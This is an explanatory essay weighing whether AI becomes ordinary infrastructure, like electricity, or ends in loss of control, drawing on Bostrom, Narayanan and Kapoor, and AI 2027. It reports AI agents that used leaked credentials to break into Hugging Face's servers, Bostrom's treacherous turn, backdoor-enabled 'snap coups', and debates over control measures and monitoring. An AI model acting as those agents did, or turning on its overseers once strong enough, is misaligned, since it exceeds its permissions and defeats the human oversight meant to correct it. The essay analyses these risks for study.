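# Will advanced AI become ordinary infrastructure or end in catastrophe? The main scenarios and the arguments for each

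## The question and the possible outcomes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as translating text, recognising faces or writing computer programs. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. It drew wide public interest in 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT, and it has since spread to offices, schools and homes. Some researchers expect AI to become an ordinary part of life over decades, as electricity did. Others think it will erode human skills and influence, or that AI systems or the people using them will cause a disaster.

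### Where the two pictures come from

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera and was chief scientist at Baidu Research in China, did much to popularize the comparison with electricity. In a talk at Stanford, he said he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform within several years, just as electricity had transformed almost everything a century before (Lynch, 2017). He expected obstacles, because data were scarce, skilled people were even scarcer, and a firm could not simply download a program and apply it to its own business. He worried more about lost jobs than about machines seizing power, a fear he considered absurdly early, like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he saw no clear path to a sentient machine.

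Ng was describing what economists call a general-purpose technology: one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Infrastructure is a stricter category, meaning a shared system that many activities rely on, that users rarely notice while it works, and that is hard to do without. *The long road to a post-AI world*, a column in Arab News, points out that nobody calls a company "electricity-powered". AI in 2026 is plausibly a general-purpose technology already, but it is infrastructure only in some places, since many organisations could probably still switch it off and carry on. To become infrastructure, it has to go through diffusion, the spread of a technology through people, firms and institutions after its invention.

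Comparing AI to electricity doesn't settle how much anyone should worry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea for a country as refusing electricity a century ago. In The Citizen's *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a columnist accepted the comparison but argued that it means AI needs strict regulation too, because electricity came with wiring rules, compliance certificates and circuit breakers.

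The idea of machines taking power is older. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Irving John Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, explained how machines could become so capable. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (reprinted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

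Researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The word "unquestionably" was too strong, because the loop keeps accelerating only if thinking is the main limit on research. If experiments, computer chips or data from the outside world limit progress instead, a more capable AI system still has to wait for them.

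Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but no one did. His best-known line is that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. It is often quoted without its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is included in Bookmate's extract from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

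Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted much of that book to what happens if the condition fails. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually every area. The publisher's summary from Oxford University Press gives the core intuition that, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, human fate would come to depend on the superintelligence. The argument doesn't require the machine to be sentient. It depends on what a system can do and on the goals its behaviour serves, so Ng's reason for dismissing the danger has little bearing on Bostrom's reason for fearing it.

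Two texts published in April 2025 brought the dispute to a wide readership. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades and that people can stay in charge throughout. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon advance beyond human oversight. Both titles are easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word means neither mundane nor predictable. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors called the 2027 timeline plausible but faster than their own median expectation in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*,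 an essay they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk.

### Agents, alignment and control

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, rejects both the fearful and the utopian pictures of AI, arguing that they rest on misleading metaphors. One example is the press coverage of a 2026 incident in which AI systems under evaluation used leaked credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporters wrote of "rogue agency", as though the software had a will. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, but the underlying question remains. Loss of control depends on what the software does and whether anyone can stop it, and the main terms can be defined without reference to an inner life.

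An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little human direction between steps. Alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. A "goal" here may be only the result that the system's behaviour tends to produce. Control means limits on what a system can do that hold even if it is misaligned, such as restricted access, monitoring, or required human approval for certain actions.

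People outside the field often treat alignment and control as the same thing, but much of the disagreement depends on the difference. In their joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors agree that alignment remains unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of control will help manage the consequences. The *AI 2027* authors agree for weaker systems, but they expect those means to fail as systems become more superhuman, which would leave alignment as the only protection.

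AI takeover means that AI systems gain power over humanity against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so permanent subjugation would count even if everyone survived.

### Six outcomes

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance doctrine predicts that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many human tasks but leave states and economies recognisable. The paper acknowledges that many experts hold views from more than one camp. Amadori, Behrens and their two colleagues are not neutral, since they work at ControlAI,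 which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.

The replacement camp groups people who expect very different futures. It includes people who believe that current methods will never reach human-level intelligence, as well as Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expect dramatic progress within a few years. Sorting by cause and by who ends up with power separates these futures better and gives six outcomes. The speeds are rough estimates, not measurements, based on what each outcome's mechanism would seem to require.

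| Outcome | Driver | Speed | Who holds power at the end | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed infrastructure | Firms and public bodies rebuild their work around AI because it is useful and dependable | Decades | People and institutions, with extra leverage for the companies that supply AI | In principle, at a cost that rises with reliance |
| Levelling-off | Technical progress slows, or systems stay too unreliable for serious work | Progress stalls within years; existing tools keep spreading | Roughly those who hold it now | Yes; a research breakthrough could also restart progress |
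| Dependence with lost skills | Machines do the work that would have exercised human abilities | Years for a person, perhaps a generation for a profession | People on paper, though they can no longer check or replace the systems | Partly, while enough people can still teach the skill |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition pushes firms and states to hand work and decisions to AI | Years to decades, with no single break | AI systems and the institutions that run on them | Early on, yes; later, probably not |
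| AI takeover | Misaligned systems become able to defeat human control | Possibly very fast at the end, after a long quiet period | AI systems | No, by definition |
| Catastrophe through human use | People use AI to build weapons, attack computer networks or seize the state | Hours for a cyberattack, longer for an epidemic or a coup | The perpetrators, or nobody | It depends on the harm: societies recover from some attacks, never from extinction |

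Dependence with lost skills is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment. Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. Gradual disempowerment is a slow and lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. People who cannot do arithmetic unaided can still vote a government out, while people who keep their skills might find that their votes count for less if their government no longer needs them as workers or soldiers. Amadori and colleagues cite a version of this worry from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare such a government to the rulers of an oil state, who can draw wealth from the ground and so are under little pressure to educate or consult anyone.

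In a catastrophe caused by human use, unlike in a takeover, the AI system may do exactly what its operator intends. Aligning the system more closely with its operator would not help and could make the outcome worse. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system, perhaps through a backdoor planted by one engineer, uses it to subvert every existing political and military authority.

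### Smooth adoption and later loss of control

Several of these outcomes can happen to the same society, in sequence or together, so they don't fit on a single scale from harmless to fatal. Progress might level off, and a small group might still use existing systems for an attack. Workers might lose their skills while AI becomes good infrastructure, and losing those skills would make the infrastructure harder to give up.

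Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how AI adoption could go well for years and then fail. In this scenario, AI comes to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a drone kills civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement in the software, engineers build smarter software, and accidents fall. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, which is true of weak systems. Then a research group tests a far more general system in a closed environment, finds that it cooperates, and releases it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so once it is strong enough to prevail.

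An AI system could turn against people without having planned to in advance. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it has few options, it gives helpful answers and earns money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. The system's goal never changes in this example, and its earlier good behavior was not faked, but it behaved well because it lacked alternatives.

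This thought experiment shows that the sequence is coherent but gives little indication of how likely it is. The theory is also hard to test because it predicts good behaviour right up to the disaster, so observing good behaviour is almost no evidence against it. People who expect AI to become ordinary infrastructure, like electricity, can reasonably object that this makes the theory too easy to maintain. Even so, a smooth decade would not show that the future is safe, because both theories predict one.

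The same adoption that makes AI infrastructure could, by itself, lead to loss of control. Amadori and colleagues list reliance among the ways humanity might lose control of superintelligence. In this scenario, organisations delegate more decisions as systems get better, particularly where they fear falling behind a less hesitant competitor, and eventually nobody dares to switch the systems off.

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in 2025, have more in common than their reputations suggest. In a joint essay in Asterisk, the two sides define strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will broadly behave as a normal technology before that point, and that the result would not be normal at all if someone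 developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think that building strong AGI would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. *AI 2027* predicts a sharp acceleration once AI systems fully automate AI research.

That makes the dispute hard to settle early. At a workshop in July 2025, some of the essay's authors spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Recursive self-improvement is the most promising sign to watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they concede that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

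The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity and is the first OpenAI has released at its High level for AI self-improvement. On ordinary work, however, the results are weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's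 internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is widening.

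## How electricity became infrastructure

Electric power went on sale in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1919. That delay is the main historical evidence for expecting AI to spread slowly. Electricity also caused fires and electrocutions, and one blackout hit 50 million people, so a technology can become ordinary and still do a lot of damage.

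### The first power stations and motors

Thomas Edison built generating stations at Pearl Street in Manhattan and Holborn in London in 1881, and within a year he was selling electricity as a commodity (BBC, *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*). People wanted electric light mainly at night, which left generators underused by day. Edison's company encouraged factories to buy motors because daytime power cost little extra to supply (Warren Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883.

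The use of electric motors in factories grew fast from a tiny base. *Power in manufacturing*, a table of historical statistics by Atack and Bateman, puts their capacity at 15,000 horsepower in 1889 and nearly 4.6 million in 1909. Steam was still dominant for most of that time. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up under 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Homes were also slow to adopt electricity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that only 3 percent of American homes, and 8 percent of those in cities, had electric light in 1899. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

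### Why replacing the engine brought little

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

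The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with electric motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This made sense for Taftville, which could now use water power from a dam upriver, but a factory with a good steam engine had little reason to replace it. Devine estimates that energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product. Even a better arrangement, with a separate motor and a short shaft for each group of machines, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of roughly 0.1 to 0.75 percent of production costs.

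The large gains came from replacing the shafts with a separate motor for each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order the work moved through them. Overhead cranes could go anywhere because no belts were in the way, and rooms became lighter and cleaner. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Those were manufacturers' own estimates, so they may well be too high, but they are far larger than any possible saving on coal.

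Engineers knew this in 1901, but unit drive became common only after the First World War. This was partly because most machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and cheap power from utilities arrived late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay mainly to the old factories, which still worked and were unprofitable to replace. A chapter from the National Academies Press instead describes the resistance as "more mental than economic or technical".

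The economic explanation looks stronger, since utilities found it much easier to sell unit drive to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already had their own generators. But habits of thought also mattered, because for much of the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity as a way to bring power to a building and gave little thought to how they could use it inside.

### The productivity gains of the 1920s

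Economists measure efficiency by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, this measure grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

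Electricity was only part of the cause of the 1920s productivity surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just as the technology made it possible. The surge may have depended partly on this coincidence, which weakens the case for expecting a similar one from AI on a similar schedule.

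Newer research complicates the story of a long delay. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940, making use of some places' chance proximity to early hydroelectric plants, and found "rapid and long-lasting" gains in labour productivity. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not, with mixed effects on workers. These results could be consistent with slow national growth if each adopter gained quickly but most factories adopted late. Workers in the industries that move first could then face rapid change even while the national average rises slowly.

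In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Narayanan used the factory story to argue that AI agents will not be "drop-in replacements" for workers. He said firms will have to reorganise around AI, and the AI companies cannot do that for them, just as it was not the electric utility's job to redesign factories. But in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers, with free engineering and installation, because it sold more power when customers used it well. AI companies have the same incentive, and their help could shorten the delay.

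### How people made electricity safe

In early electrical systems, arc lamps and badly insulated wires started fires, and overhead lines killed people in the street. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan when he touched a telegraph wire that was in contact with a high-voltage line. The city soon sent crews to cut down overhead wires.

Insurers did much of the early safety work because they had to pay for electrical fires. In 1893 they had an engineer, William Merrill, inspect the wiring at the Chicago world's fair, and a year later he set up a testing laboratory with their backing. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies electrical products. In 1897 insurers, engineers and the electrical industry merged several rival wiring codes into the National Electrical Code. Over time, cities and states wrote the code into law, hired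 inspectors and licensed electricians.

All of this depended on electricity being predictable. Engineers could calculate how hot a wire of a given thickness would get, so a code could set a limit and an inspector could check it. Better designs also removed some hazards. Devine describes a South Carolina textile mill that chose alternating-current motors, which did not throw sparks into air full of lint. Factories that gave up belts no longer needed holes in their floors, through which fires had spread, so many paid lower insurance premiums.

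New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions in 1907 to regulate utilities' prices and service, and most other states followed. Utilities generally got a local monopoly and accepted regulated rates in return. State regulation let them largely escape control by town governments, as David and Wright point out, and helped investors put money into large regional networks. The price of power, adjusted for inflation, then fell substantially. In London, by contrast, local politics preserved many small, incompatible systems long after Chicago had consolidated its own, according to Thomas Hughes's *Networks of Power* (1983).

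### How dependence grew

Factories gradually stopped making their own power. In 1909, 64 percent of their motor capacity ran on electricity generated on site, but by 1919, 57 percent ran on electricity from utilities. A broken shaft had once stopped a whole room of machines. Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, so a broken motor stopped only one machine. But a fault in the utility's network could now stop every customer at once.

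On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. An American and Canadian task force traced the blackout to Ohio, where the alarm software in a utility's control room had failed without the operators noticing. Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees that the utility had not trimmed. Their load shifted to other lines, which overloaded and disconnected. In its last stage the failure spread across the region in about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units. Parts of the United States had no power for up to four days, and the task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the country $4 billion to $10 billion.

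The grid recovered because automatic switches had disconnected most of the equipment before it could be damaged, and because crews knew how to restart it. The industry and lawmakers took longer to learn from such failures. After an earlier blackout, in 1965, cut off about 30 million people in the same part of the continent, the industry adopted voluntary reliability rules. Congress did not provide for mandatory rules until 2005.

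### The objection to the comparison itself

Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, thinks the comparison with electricity has political effects. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk from November, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal puts it into a story in which technology always moves towards "progress" and people can only go along. She thinks this hides questions of power. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers protect their work from political scrutiny by presenting it as neutral. Watters rejects predictions of doom for much the same reason, since they also leave people no choice.

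Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Watters takes "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said repeatedly that they don't mean mundane. Other critics of AI use the phrase without endorsing the technology. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, for example, uses it to connect AI with questions writing teachers have wrestled with for decades, and states explicitly that the aim is not to normalise AI.

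Electricity looks inevitable and benign in hindsight because people fought over it, and the results differed from city to city. It is also a flattering comparison for AI. Leaded petrol was useful and spread almost everywhere too, and governments then spent decades getting rid of it. The comparison is only useful if one asks which features of electricity led to a good outcome and whether AI has them.

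### Which features of electricity AI shares

**Electricity's harms were mostly local and visible.** A faulty wire burned down one building, investigators could often find the cause, and insurers could count such fires and set premiums. But smoke and carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations travelled far and were easy to ignore. AI's harms mostly do not fit this description. A driverless car crash is local and visible, but a model that misjudges loan applications can repeat the error wherever lenders use it, and no single applicant can see the pattern. Many services that share a model can also fail together, much as the grid did in 2003.

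**People could repair electrical failures.** They can also repair many everyday AI failures, and a company can often restore an earlier version of its software much faster than a crew can rebuild a power line. But this doesn't work for models that developers have published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies. Repair also requires people who still understand the work the system was doing.

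Unlike electricity, an AI agent can have aims, and it may try another route when something blocks the first, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did. This undermines testing, the method that made electricity safe. Underwriters Laboratories could test a lamp and expect it to behave the same way in a kitchen, but an AI system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass its tests and could still become dangerous later. This part of the comparison therefore fails, and how much that matters depends on whether control measures can contain such systems.

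People had to redesign factories around electric motors, so electrification went no faster than managers, engineers and builders could work. Whether AI faces the same limit is disputed. Narayanan said in a talk that the deepest reorganisation had not really started, even in software engineering, and would take decades, barring a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. But AI can already write software, which is part of the reorganisation, and an office can change its software without tearing down a building. If old factories were the main reason for electricity's delay, AI should spread faster. It could take just as long if the main reason was that people had to learn a new way of organising work, unless AI systems come to do much of that learning.

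## Why AI's effects could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but think its effects on the economy will take decades. A better model changes little until someone builds it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations restructure around it. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, which puzzled them. They replied in their guide that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

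### Four stages between a model and the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and its own factors that slow it. His running example was software, a field that adopted AI early.

| Stage | In software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Benchmarks, which are standard tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
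| Products | Companies build code editors and coding agents on those models | Trials of how much the tool helps professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Programmers try the tools and work out good habits | Surveys | People learn slowly, and some errors are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Perhaps each team gets software made for its own needs | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

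The argument that something will slow progress in AI methods themselves is the weakest. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. But they don't need methods to improve slowly, since they intend their overall argument to hold however fast methods improve.

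Turning a method into a product is harder than it looks, because a system that usually gets a task right may be useless if its errors are serious. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round put people at risk. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that developers have to wait for real-world data and that people may not want systems tested on them in the meantime. A coding agent can run its program, detect failures and try again without hurting anyone, so fast progress in software is a poor guide to how quickly AI will advance in medicine or transport.

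During early adoption, users find out what a product is good for. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and largely accepting whatever the AI writes. They learned that this was a poor way to build software that customers depend on. Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that they now have more sophisticated ways of working with agents. Habit can also keep people from using an upgrade, even a free one. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, their use rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor offer the low figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the rise shows that a company can sometimes redesign a product so that users have less to learn.

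Adaptation is the slowest stage. In the keynote, Narayanan suggested, while acknowledging that he was speculating, that if coding agents could one day write ten million lines of code without many bugs or security holes, it would make less sense for billions of people to share one program. Firms might develop their own software, and software companies might no longer be needed. He bases his estimate that adaptation takes decades mostly on earlier technologies, above all the electrified factory. OpenAI is already trying to speed up adaptation by sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers.

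### Limits outside the AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however good the software that designed the drug. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by the delay are obvious to everyone.

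Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same idea to safety. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. More capable AI systems might gain more power, which might lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop it from gaining that power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, audit it regularly, and add circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival.

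This account combines limits that no company can change, such as how fast patients respond in a drug trial, with limits that a company can easily lift. For example, a manager under pressure can give an AI agent access to the payments system in an afternoon. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, they are partly describing and partly advising. They expect market forces to do the most to keep AI under control, and their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But car crashes are public and regulators could revoke a licence, so the example may not apply to software that fails unnoticed inside an office.

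"AI as Normal Technology" says that its economic and safety arguments share little beyond a few premises. The economic argument is that more capable AI will not by itself overcome the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it this way isn't especially hard. Someone could therefore consistently believe that offices will take thirty years to reorganise and that a single badly controlled system could do terrible damage next year.

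### Work as directing and checking AI

If AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They compare this to factory work, which once meant moving and shaping things by hand and now often means supervising machines. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, guard the cargo, talk to customers and do paperwork, so software that drives on the motorway does only part of their job.

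Arvind Narayanan uses radiology to warn against predicting AI's effect on jobs by counting the tasks it can do. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He says this does not seem to be because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

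By 2026 Narayanan was conceding that AI would do more. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. Humans would keep the work between such tasks, where part of the job is to figure out what to do next. He thinks people will be very unlikely to hand this work over because of "unknown unknowns". These are a reason for caution, but competition may not reward it. If AI systems became better than people at noticing what had gone wrong, a firm would save money by letting them do the checking too.

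### The AI Futures Project's reply

The most detailed rebuttal came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, co-written by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, disputes six of the essay's claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has firm speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that nobody needs to prepare yet for distant risks.

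The two sides look at different users to judge how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 systems that predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as which defendants will reoffend, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also described a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The AI Futures Project replied that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The project also cited Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself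 "MechaHitler" after an untested update, was briefly taken offline, and then resumed answering millions of people's questions.

The two sides give very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures can't be measuring the same behaviour, and neither shows how often the AI changed what the doctor did.

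A more serious objection is that AI may not need to spread widely to have large effects. In *AI 2027*, the decisive users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has few regulators to satisfy and already knows how to use its own models, so most of the four-stage argument doesn't apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. If a few organisations could transform the world by themselves, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not protect people from the effects.

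The AI Futures Project is less convincing on how quickly AI could take effect. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive within months, the two decades that self-driving cars needed must reflect how much data current AI requires, and that future systems may need less. Needing less data would shorten the learning but not necessarily the testing. Examiners can pass a teenager after one short drive because we have a century of experience with human drivers, and we have no such record for a new machine.

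On control, they compare ordinary computer security with espionage. A company can protect itself against most criminals with good passwords and filters, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about disloyal staff. They expect advanced AI to pose a problem more like the agency's, so control measures would mainly buy time. Despite these disagreements, they count Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

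Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, saying that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us". They fairly objected to a passage where he argues that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. They had never claimed that it did, since they measure human ability by what people can do with their tools and training. But that objection doesn't address the point about AI companies and armies. On AI companies, they reply that self-improvement would leave the external limits in place, which is what the other side disputes.

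### What both sides signed

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, "Common Ground", in Asterisk, with eleven points of agreement. They all thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark that the leading companies were then reporting. But none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both could happen because a system that does well on average may still fail in rare cases in ways no travel agent would.

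They also agreed that current AI should not autonomously control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems. They agreed too that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, however far it eventually went.

They agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal technology, and this matters most for the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of work depends on people moving to new tasks when old ones disappear, and strong AGI would by definition be better at that than people. The two don't expect such a system soon, and think humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. When the essay appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed it had median estimates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

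By July 2026 Narayanan had made this concession part of his main claim. In the keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide had presented the framework as correct even if AI began to improve itself, with doubts about this only in a footnote. The new wording is easier to defend, but it leaves open how likely the discontinuity is, which is most of what the two camps disagree about.

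### The forecasting prediction

The framework is hard to test because it fits both fast and slow progress in the laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor made two concrete predictions in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that humans are already close to the best possible performance in both areas, since much of the remaining error comes from chance.

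AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast real events, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The professionals also beat the 173 bots in its January to April tournament, which had 297 scored questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

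Forecasters had not expected this. That summer, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning. He also noted that such a contest has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) called the recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than rigorous head-to-head tests, even though its writer, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, has a reason to promote the bots.

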